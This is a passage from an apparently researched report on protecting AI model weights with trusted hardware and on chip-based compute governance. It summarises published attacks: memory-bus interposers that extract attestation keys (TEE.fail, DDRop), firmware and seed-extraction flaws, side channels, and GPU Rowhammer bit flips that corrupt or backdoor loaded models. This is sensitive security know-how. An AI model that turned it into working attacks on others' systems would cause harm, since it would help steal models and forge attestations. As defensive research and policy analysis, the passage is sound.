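Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, wanted to protect finished models. They give each tensor *k* a score

I = A × (1 − cos(v, p))

Here *A* measures how much the tensor's weights contributed, on average, to reducing the error in training. The map *v* shows which parts of an image influence the decision at that tensor in the private model, and *p* shows the same for the public model. If the maps are the same, their cosine similarity is 1 and the score is 0, however important the tensor is, because a thief can get an equivalent tensor from the public model. For example, a tensor with A = 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.08, while one with A = 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.24 and gets protection first.

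The developer decides how many tensors to protect by simulating a theft of the model. The simulated thief copies the unprotected tensors into a public model and trains it on the private model's answers. The developer stops adding protection when this copy learns about as slowly as one made with the whole model protected. The first few rounds of training are enough to judge this, which reduces the work from 100 rounds to about 11 on average.

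*TensorShield* then runs each protected tensor in the TEE, or in disguised form on the GPU if that is faster. It masks only the intermediate results that would help with membership inference.

The experiments used four image classifiers (MobileNetV2, ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG16) and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet), on a HiKey 960 and a Raspberry Pi 3B+. Copies stolen from the partly protected models were on average 1.03 times as accurate as copies stolen when the TEE hid the whole model, and membership inference worked no better. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, protecting about 8 per cent of the weights was enough to achieve this. Protecting the last four layers, as DarkneTZ does, covered more than 85 per cent of the weights but did not stop the theft.

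The speed comparison includes two systems that protect every layer. Occlumency runs them all in the TEE, and GroupCover disguises the linear ones and sends them to the GPU. These are the times for one answer from ResNet18 on the HiKey:

| Dataset | Occlumency | GroupCover | TensorShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.299 s | 0.926 s | 0.124 s |
| STL-10 | 1.368 s | 1.083 s | 0.628 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.821 s | Out of memory | 0.863 s |

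On the HiKey, *TensorShield* was on average 4.3 times as fast as Occlumency across all models, and 16.9 times as fast at best. It used about 70 per cent less energy than Occlumency and only 7 per cent more than an unprotected model on the GPU. On the Raspberry Pi, which has no usable GPU acceleration, it was on average 2.1 times as fast as Occlumency.

These results are good evidence that the defence resists the attack that defeated DarkneTZ, but weaker evidence that it resists other attacks. Sun, Jiang and colleagues used the same theft method, Knockoff Nets, both to choose the tensors and to test the choice. A thief with a different method, or with more than 1 per cent of the training data, might get more out of the exposed weights, which were still trained on private data. The argument for TEESlice is stronger here because its exposed weights were never trained on private data. Sun, Jiang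 and colleagues also tested only image classifiers and left language models for later work.

### The trouble with cheap disguises

Disguising the weights is more attractive for language models because so much of their computation is multiplication by large sets of weights, but a good disguise is hard to design. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out that adding independent random noise to every weight would hide the weights well. But removing the noise from the answer would take the TEE as much computation as the original multiplication, so there would be no reason to use the GPU. Designers therefore use changes that take less computation to undo, such as shuffling columns of weights, multiplying them by secret numbers or adding a simple pattern. These changes leave traces that an attacker can match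 with the public model.

Zhou and colleagues' attack produced accurate copies of models protected by three recent designs, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. ArrowCloak was a response to an earlier attack, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another way to break it. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that reduced the thief's success to the black-box level on average. However, they tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new disguise, and they don't claim it is secure in general.

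The masks on data passing to the GPU have a similar problem. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, examined systems that save time by preparing a few secret masks at start-up and combining them in new proportions for each request. Because every request reuses the same few masks, an attacker who records enough requests can work them out. The researchers recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes.

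This matters for *TensorShield* too, because any critical tensor that it sends to the GPU is only as safe as its disguise.

### Protecting the whole model with Arm's newer design

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) would make partitioning unnecessary, at least for models that can run on an ordinary processor. It adds confidential virtual machines, called realms, to phones and similar devices. Realms support attestation and can have much more memory than TrustZone normally offers.

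*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight models, from a 9-megabyte AlexNet to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. Running a model in a realm took 17 to 22 per cent more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine.

No chip with CCA existed when the researchers did this work, so they used Arm's simulator. It counts instructions accurately but doesn't reproduce how a real chip's memory behaves, and they warn against treating the figures as real slowdowns. Both virtual machines ran only on the processor. Realms could not yet use a GPU or a dedicated AI chip, so for a model that normally runs on one of these, the true overhead could be far higher than 22 per cent.

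Hiding the whole model in the realm left much of the privacy problem in place. An attacker who saw only the model's answers succeeded at membership inference 8.3 percentage points less often, on average, than one who could read the weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the success rate fell from 91.9 to 85.8 per cent when the attacker had as much similar data as the developer had used for training. The answers still revealed a good deal about the training data, and no TEE can prevent that if the user is supposed to see the answers.

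### Theft, alteration and input leakage

Most research on protecting models on devices is about theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences, published between 2019 and 2025, and sorted them by type of attack. The "privacy" category includes leaks of both training data and the user's inputs. Misleading inputs are those an attacker designs to make an unaltered model give a wrong answer.

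| Kind of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
| Privacy | 2 | 10 |
| Alteration of the model or its results | 2 | 3 |
| Physical attacks, including side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Misleading inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Exhausting the device's resources | 1 | 0 |

Altering a model isn't necessarily difficult, even though few papers study it. One attack in the review could insert a hidden behaviour into the models of 54 out of 116 Android apps without retraining them. Partitioning alone doesn't prevent such changes, because the attacker controls the part outside the protected hardware and can make the GPU return false results. Sun, Sun and colleagues exclude this problem from ShadowNet's scope, and *TensorShield* assumes that the system detects any alteration.

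TEESlice includes a check. Before the model runs, the developer or the TEE picks a secret random vector *s* and calculates **Ws**, where **W** is a layer's set of weights. If the GPU claims that multiplying input **h** by **W** gives **y**, the TEE tests whether

**y** · **s** = **h** · (**Ws**)

which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. A false **y** would almost certainly fail the test as long as the attacker doesn't know *s*. Two other systems, SOTER and TSQP, mix questions with known answers into the GPU's work. Saini and colleagues could identify these questions, again because the systems built them from a small fixed set, so an attacker could answer them honestly and falsify the rest.

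Researchers who study partitioning give less attention to leaks of the user's inputs because they usually assume that the user is the attacker. For this reason, *TensorShield* does not try to hide inputs. That assumption is wrong if the attacker is malware on the user's phone. Some of the reviewed systems do protect inputs, including one that scrambles intermediate data that an attacker could use to reconstruct a conversation with a language model.

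An attacker can also change an input before it reaches the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that did this in about 82 per cent of 320 apps by altering the code that prepares images. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model, so hiding its weights would not have prevented the attack. CCA also leaves inputs exposed, because a realm protects the model but not the camera or sensor that supplies its data.

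## How have these protections been broken?

Key release, partitioning and most attestation depend on the TEE's secrets staying protected. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers extracted keys from the TEEs in current Intel and AMD servers and forged their attestations. On GPUs without a TEE, they damaged models that were already loaded. Each protection relied on a false assumption, such as that nobody would touch the server's memory or that the trusted firmware was sound.

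### Eavesdropping on the memory

A server's main memory is on removable modules outside the processor, so data travel to and from the processor over exposed wiring. An attacker can put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a module to record or change the data, which is why TEEs encrypt them. Companies that rely on TEEs have often argued that such attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment, and earlier research put the cost at about $170,000.

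The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) was the first to read the traffic of DDR5, the memory in current servers. It used an interposer built for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. The attack worked on Intel's SGX and TDX and on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

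The researchers extracted the private key on which an Intel machine's attestations depend, even though the machine was fully updated and Intel's own checks rated it as trusted. With the key, they could sign any attestation they liked on any computer, even one without a TEE.

The cause was the way the processor encrypts memory. In outline, it turns data P into

C = E(K, a, P)

where K is a key that stays inside the processor and a is the memory address. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always give the same C. Engineers call this deterministic encryption. Suppose a program repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address, and an observer sees 7f3a, 7f3a, c901, 7f3a. The observer can tell that the third answer differed from the others, and learning any one answer reveals all four.

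The attestation key leaked in a similar way. To sign a report, the processor picks a secret one-time number and uses it piece by piece to look up values in a table in memory. Because the encryption is deterministic, an observer can tell which entry the processor fetched, and each entry gives away a piece of the number. That is enough to find the private key d, since in this type of signature

d = (s·t − z) / r (mod n)

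where t is the one-time number, r and s are the two parts of the signature, z comes from the hash of the message, and n is a public constant. A single signature therefore exposed the key.

Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger guarantees so that its server processors could protect up to a terabyte. To produce a different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data, a processor needs something like a counter for each block of memory, and it has to store and protect all the counters too.

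The researchers also got past Nvidia's attestation without breaking the GPU. They forged the Intel report and presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own. Their language-model application then passed Nvidia's checks while running with no TEE protection. Embedding the GPU's report in the processor's attestation, as Manifold does, doesn't prevent this, because whoever has the processor's key can sign any combination of reports.

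Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory had appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap, from the same universities as TEE.fail, also read the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changed the traffic so that two addresses referred to the same piece of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that this evades the processors' checks for duplicate addresses, which run only at start-up.

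### Feeding the processor old data

A processor with deterministic encryption also lacks freshness, the guarantee that the data it reads are current. Old data still decrypt correctly, so if a new value never reaches the memory, the processor keeps using the previous one.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, exploited this with an interposer that makes the memory discard chosen writes. The attack is the first to change DDR5 traffic rather than just read it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Somebody has to visit the server once to install the device, which takes minutes, but the rest of the attack happens in software.

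On TDX, the researchers discarded writes that Intel's firmware makes when it sets up its records of which virtual machine owns which memory. The old contents, which the researchers had chosen, stayed in place and gave them access to protected memory. They could then read a victim virtual machine's data and restore its settings so that its attestation looked normal.

An attacker could also start a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrite its launch measurement with that of an approved one. Intel's firmware would then sign the false measurement with its real key. Revoking stolen keys doesn't prevent this attack, because it doesn't require stealing a key.

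The table compares the four devices. Keysight, a maker of electronic test equipment, gives the costs of the two DDR4 attacks (2025). All four attacks need physical access.

| Attack | Memory | Cost | Products affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and changing SGX memory; false attestations on SEV-SNP |
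| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading protected memory and forging attestations on TDX; less on SEV-SNP |

The costs don't include the researchers' own work, which was probably the largest expense. But the DDRop team has published its circuit designs and code, so later attackers can skip most of that work.

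### Flaws in the trusted firmware

Other attacks need no physical access, only control of the host's software, which is exactly what a TEE is supposed to withstand.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX firmware. The worst let the host take over a protected virtual machine completely by opening it to debugging during live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. The other four let a malicious host or virtual machine read some of the firmware's confidential memory. Intel supplied corrected firmware between September and December 2025, before the flaws became public in February 2026. It then planned an update to attestation so that customers could check whether a server had the corrections.

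AMD had a comparable problem with Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. When a server starts, AMD's security processor sets up a table recording who may use each page of memory. The host's start-up firmware helps configure the connections inside the chip, and a malicious version could prevent the table from being written while the security processor still reported success. The host could then read and change protected memory or forge attestations, and the attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The host could also switch on debugging after a customer had attested the machine, without the customer's software detecting it. AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of its server processors.

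Both companies could correct these flaws because they were in replaceable firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a more lasting problem in Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Each chip has a secret seed in its fuses, and AMD derives a different attestation key from it for each firmware version. In simplified form,

S₂₅₅ = root seed, and Sᵥ₋₁ = H(Sᵥ)

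where H is a hash and Sᵥ is the secret that version v receives. Firmware version 11 can compute version 10's secret by hashing its own once more, but version 10 can't reverse the hash to get version 11's. An attacker who takes over old, flawed firmware therefore shouldn't be able to pass it off as the current version.

This arrangement fails if an attacker gets the root seed, because every version's secret is derived from it. Shen and Qin extracted the seed using only software. They exploited the fuses' lack of write protection and a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 in the chip's read-only start-up code. They could then forge attestations for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not yet released. A firmware update can't fix this, because the new version's key would be derived from the same stolen seed.

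AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on the flaw it had already disclosed. That is a weak answer for customers who rely on attestation from these chips, because the earlier flaw is in code that nobody can change and the host can reinstall the old firmware the attack requires.

### What protected programs give away

A TEE can leak information through its behaviour, known as a side channel, even while its memory stays encrypted. HyperTheft, an attack from 2024, used a side channel to recover weights from models running inside TEEs. It relied on the same deterministic encryption as TEE.fail, but needed no interposer because host software could read the encrypted memory and track which values changed. Shen and Qin also cite a 2025 follow-up, CipherSteal, which recovered users' inputs to protected models.

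AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding that stops the host's software from reading the encrypted memory. But it doesn't cover the wiring, so Chuang and colleagues could still read the ciphertext with their interposer.

The pattern of a program's memory use can also reveal a model's weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes how to recover weights from models in SGX without physical access or the model's output probabilities. Activation functions are the simple steps between a network's layers. If their code takes different paths for different numbers, an operating system that tracks which parts of memory the program uses can learn something about those numbers. Programmers can prevent this by writing code that always follows the same path, but they have to do this in every part of the program that handles secrets.

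A newer tool, TDXRay, lets the host track which memory a TDX virtual machine uses, by page (usually 4,096 bytes) or by cache line (usually 64 bytes). In *TDXRay*, a notice about whether the findings affect its own products, AMD classifies the techniques as known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Customers may not expect this exclusion, because the techniques run entirely in the host's software.

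An attacker near the machine can also try to recover a model's weights by measuring the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off. *Kraken* (2026) studies this on GPUs, both close up and from further away. A GPU uses the same weight in many calculations, so the attacker has many chances to measure it. Recovering billions of weights would still be hard. But many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, and a thief who has the public model needs to recover only those.

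### Changing a model after it has loaded

Memory cells store bits as tiny electric charges. If a program reads one row of cells often enough in a short time, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change another user's data.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed for the first time that Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, works on a discrete GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000. The attacker needs no special equipment, only permission to run programs on a GPU the victim also uses. The attack flipped only eight bits across four memory banks, but a single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 per cent.

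One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size, and some digits. The top bit of the exponent is worth 16 powers of two, so flipping it from 0 to 1 turns a weight of 0.5 into

0.5 × 2¹⁶ = 32,768

and this huge value overwhelms the other values it is added to.

Launch-time attestation would not reveal the change. Even if it included a hash of the weights, the loading program would have computed that hash before the bit flip. To find the damage, the operator would have to rehash the weights in GPU memory or regularly test the model on questions with known answers. These tests would easily expose a model that had lost most of its accuracy, but they might miss a hidden backdoor. In earlier studies, researchers inserted such backdoors by flipping bits.

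After GPUHammer, Nvidia recommended error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors. ECC stopped the attack because GPUHammer flipped so few bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then described a way to flip about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 before. Nvidia's ECC can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but if three are wrong, it can change the block to another wrong value without reporting an error.

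With ECC switched on, the GPUThor attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on average, and each one stopped the GPU until somebody reset it. The researchers also gained full control of the host computer. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) lists their advice to avoid sharing GPUs between customers, restrict untrusted programs and watch the error counters.

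Rowhammer can lead to theft as well as tampering. *GPUBreach* (2026) used it to corrupt the tables that control access to a GPU's memory, which let the attacker read and write all of that memory. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise*, the researchers reduced a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to zero and showed that an attacker could copy a language model's weights under certain conditions.

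These experiments used workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory and no confidential mode. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory instead. Laboratory tests have flipped bits in an older version of that memory, but none of these studies attacked an H100 or any other GPU in confidential mode. They show that a model can change unnoticed after a valid check, but not that an outsider can change a model running on an H100 in confidential mode.

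### Do physical attacks lie outside the threat model?

Intel and AMD do not dispute these findings about physical access, but say their TEEs were never meant to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) calls the attack out of scope. Both companies also place DDRop outside their threat models because it requires physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

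The reply is fairly convincing for a guarded cloud site. An attacker must both control the server's software and visit the machine, which rules out a remote intruder and may rule out a technician who can reach the server but doesn't control its software. A cloud company can make the attack much harder by giving these two kinds of access to different staff, searching visitors and inspecting new memory modules.

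The attack is still possible. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that it could happen through insiders, tampering during delivery, or governments that compel access. The cloud company also has everything the attack requires, so its customers still have to trust it not to open the server.

The reply doesn't help a developer whose model runs on a machine that a customer or a state owns. The owner controls both the software and the hardware. In the earlier example of a bank that runs a laboratory's encrypted model, the bank could use a device costing $1,000 or less to extract its processor's attestation key, then use the key to make an ordinary server appear protected. The key broker would release the model's key, and the bank could copy the weights of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A contract or the threat of a lawsuit might deter a bank, but probably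 not a hostile state.

### How one stolen key affects other machines

An attestation shows that its signer has a key certified by the chip's maker. Verifiers treat this as proof that a genuine, protected chip produced the attestation, but it is proof only while the key stays inside the chip. Many key-release policies accept any chip of an approved type, so a forger with the signing key from one such chip can claim to be running any approved software.

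Suppose a laboratory sends the same model to 50 banks, and one bank extracts a key and obtains the weights. The other 49 banks' TEEs still work, but the model they protect is no longer secret. A hospital that wants to send patient records to a rented server has a related problem, because it cannot tell a forged attestation report from a genuine one.

Damage spreads faster when machines share a secret. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all keep the same master key inside SGX. They extracted a key from one machine, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read the whole network's confidential data.

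An attacker who can divert the connection may not need to forge an attestation report. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None of them prevented an attack in which the client checks a sound server but sends its data to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI. Including a connection's key in the signed evidence is therefore less reliable than it seems, because the evidence identifies the software but not the particular machine the client meant to reach.

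### Remedies available by late 2026

The most direct remedy for the memory attacks is encryption that varies with each write and detects old data. No current Intel or AMD server processor has it for the large memories that TEEs now protect. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so customers would need new chips. Intel also plans to replace SGX with TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but TEE.fail and DDRop broke TDX too.

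Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models offer a partial remedy, a cryptographic integrity mode that checks encrypted memory for tampering. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode also stops attackers from using DDRop to tamper with other customers' virtual machines, but they can still forge the launch measurement of their own machines. Intel does not claim that it prevents the kind of eavesdropping used in TEE.fail.

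Key revocation works well when a flaw is public and an update corrects it, as with the TDX firmware. It works less well against a stolen key, because the chip's maker has to learn which key the attacker has, and a thief who uses the key quietly may never give the maker a reason to revoke it. A cautious customer can refuse the whole generation of Milan processors.

Proof of location deals with stolen keys more directly. If a verifier accepts only listed processors in guarded buildings, a key stolen from a server elsewhere is useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were adopting such lists or other location checks after TEE.fail. Intel's processors also let a platform's owner show during attestation which machines it controls. These measures suit large cloud companies but do little for networks of anonymous owners. They also do little for a developer whose customer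 insists on keeping the server, since the possible attacker then holds the listed machine.

For that developer, the hardware has to withstand tampering by its owner. AMD has announced a step in this direction, a family of Versal chips with a protective layer that senses physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if somebody removes the layer. Samples are due only in the second half of 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, and AMD cautions that the chips are not tamper-proof. They are meant for defence, networking and industrial equipment and are not server processors or data-centre GPUs. The layer covers only the chip, so it would not by itself stop an interposer on the memory wiring. Stopping one would take a sealed case around the processor, the memory and the connections between them, with sensors that erase the keys when somebody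 opens it.

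## Can a chip refuse a job that breaks a rule?

The controls described so far mostly protect a model's owner from whoever runs the machine. Policy researchers have proposed using similar hardware to make the chip's owner follow rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. If the owner broke the rule, the chip would stop or slow down, or outsiders would at least see that the signed evidence of compliance was missing.

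Refusing a job that breaks a rule is difficult because a chip has little information about the job it is part of. Training a language model and using one to answer a question both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, each handles only a small share of the work.

### A licence that runs out

Offline licensing, the CNAS proposal for chips that use up a licence as they compute, avoids this difficulty by applying the same limit to every job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses it as an option for less trusted buyers or for a future in which AI has become more dangerous. The report is based on a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

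In outline, a regulator or manufacturer issues the licence

L = Sign(g, c ∥ v ∥ q)

where g is the issuer's private key, c identifies the chip, v is a serial number and q is the number of operations allowed. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into it. It also checks that c is its own identity, so the owner can't use one licence on many chips, and that v is higher than the last serial number it accepted, so the owner can't use a licence twice. A meter then subtracts from q as the chip works. When q reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

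For example, an Nvidia H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit integers. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last

10²¹ / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 505,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

at full speed, and longer if the chip sat idle. A licence could expire on a fixed date instead if the chip had a trustworthy clock.

The chip never has to connect to the internet, because the owner can fetch the licence on another computer and transfer it to the chip. A smuggled chip stops working once its last licence runs out, so the issuer doesn't need to send a shut-off command.

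A licence like this does not distinguish a hospital's work from a weapons laboratory's. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest renewing a licence only after auditors receive evidence that the chip's recent use followed the rules. They think new firmware could add licensing to some existing chips. However, an attacker with physical access might replace that firmware and disturb the chip's power supply just as it checks the signature, which can make the chip accept a false one. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check.

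### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold chips that slowed down when they detected a particular job. In early 2021 its gaming cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. That February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half the normal speed. The driver would look for signs of mining. According to the company, the driver, the card's firmware and the chip also authenticated one another, so that nobody could remove the limit by altering the driver alone.

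A month later, Nvidia published a test driver for developers that mistakenly included internal code to switch the limiter off on some RTX 3060s. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. The chip and firmware apparently accepted the driver because it was a genuine Nvidia one.

From May 2021, Nvidia sold new versions of several other cards with a limiter. By August, mining software reached about 70 per cent of full speed on limited cards. In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, released software that restored full speed on most of them. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

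The limiter reduced mining for over a year, but it had an easier task than a control on AI would have. Ethereum mining is a single, publicly documented calculation, whereas AI developers change their methods constantly. Miners could easily test a workaround by changing their software and seeing whether the card sped up. Petrie and Aarne expect the same problem with any check that classifies jobs by their general pattern. An owner who doesn't mind being caught can keep altering a forbidden job until it passes. The altered job may run less efficiently, so the check may still be worth having.

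### A second processor to watch the first

In a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design that relies less on recognising patterns. A small "guarantee processor" collects data about the AI chip's work and checks them against a rule. A secure enclosure around the chip and the processor is meant to prevent the owner from disconnecting the processor or giving it false data.

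In a simple version, the guarantee processor only monitors the AI chip. One existing prototype measures the chip's power use in fine detail. In a stronger version, called an interlock, the guarantee processor controls the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. It can therefore inspect them, block them, and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure.

Encryption would also let the interlock control which chips work together. Before a job starts, the developer declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then sends the key for its outgoing data only to the chips on that list. If the rule allows 1,000 chips and the developer secretly wires up 2,000, the extra ones receive data they can't decrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's links to other GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own, and that encrypting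 its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5 per cent.

To enforce a rule about the calculation itself, the guarantee processor needs to know what the chip did. The developer could declare each operation, and the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to redo the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. Suppose it checks one result in 192 at random and the chip falsifies 1,000 results. The chance that it misses all of them is

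(1 − 1/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. If only one result is false, it will almost certainly go undetected.

The guarantee processor then signs a certificate that the job met the rule. The developer can show the certificate to a regulator or a rival without revealing the model, the data or the code.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Regulators have used the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of a model's capabilities. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a figure is hard to check from outside. A developer could claim that 80 per cent of its data centre was answering users' questions when all of it was training one model. It could also present successive parts of one long run as separate projects.

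FlexHEG's method is to count every operation that could have influenced a piece of data. At the start, each AI chip is switched off long enough to clear its memory, and its interlock opens a log with its own count at zero. The count rises as the chip works. Whenever the chip sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole log, which has a separate entry for every chip whose work contributed to the data. The receiving interlock updates each entry j by

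L[j] ← max(L[j], M[j])

where L is its own log and M is the one that arrived. The total for the data is the sum of the entries.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each interlock kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A's interlock would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, both logs show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000.

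A log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, small enough to send along with the data. A full record of what those chips did would grow by about 10 gigabytes a second, too fast for a single device to store.

False figures could enter the log in several places. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock has a correct count for its own chip. That count might come from the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip or its power use. If the owner can falsify that source, the later totals will be wrong even if the additions are done correctly.

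Data from outside the cluster are another weak point. A developer could train a model elsewhere and bring in the result disguised as ordinary training data, without any record of the operations that produced it. To counter this, the interlock could record a hash of all incoming data. An auditor could later inspect the data, use the hash to confirm they are the same data, and check that they were made by humans. But an auditor who inspects only a sample of a huge dataset could miss something hidden in it.

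The other remedy is to impose a delay before the hardware accepts unexplained data. Suppose the hardware stops every run at 10²⁶ operations and accepts unexplained data only if they are at least three months old. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ by restarting from saved copies would need ten runs, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take at least 30 months in total. A delay of perhaps seconds might be enough to stop a developer from splitting one run between two clusters working at the same time.

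An attacker who broke into one enclosure could also use the keys inside to forge messages from the chips that send data to that enclosure. The count also leaves out work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

### Software, firmware, retrofit or new silicon

A developer could have some of these checks soon and the strongest ones only after years. The table summarises Petrie and Aarne's comparison.

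| Change | Strength | Main weakness | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Gives evidence of what ran | The owner can run other software instead | Shortest |
| Firmware | Can refuse to run; secure boot blocks unsigned versions | Physical attacks on secure boot; outsiders can't easily inspect closed chips | Short, if the manufacturer helps |
| Added hardware | Can watch or control the data path | Easier to disconnect or bypass | Medium; works with existing chips |
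| New silicon | Best access to data; hardest to remove | Needs the manufacturer; can't protect chips already sold | 3.7–7.9 years |

The last figure combines 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs with 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the report came out, the new chips would have taken over between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne favour added hardware because they wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished the next wave of data centres.

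They would prefer to put it in the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Data-centre operators can replace the card without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers. But the large cloud companies have their own systems for managing and encrypting their networks, and replacing these would be costly.

Software in a TEE may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to cheat. It is a weak basis for an agreement between rival states, because researchers have forged attestations using cheap devices attached to the memory wiring.

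### Why AI chips are hard to seal

Tamper-responsive enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for decades. A typical one surrounds the electronics with a fine mesh of conductors. If someone drills through the mesh, its electrical properties change and the device erases its keys. A battery powers the sensors when the device is unplugged. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four products on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the two researchers think a state probably could.

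AI chips produce far more heat than cryptographic processors. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and that heat has to get out of the enclosure. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger enclosure with the cooling inside needs openings for air or liquid, and an attacker could insert tools through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that blocks any straight path, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a sealed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

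Repairs are a problem because technicians normally open servers to replace failed parts, and an enclosure that they can open is easier to attack. Enclosing each chip separately limits what a failure costs, but requires a new design for each type of chip. Enclosing a whole rack is simpler but puts many more parts out of reach. Suppose each of the 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's large racks has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one failure is

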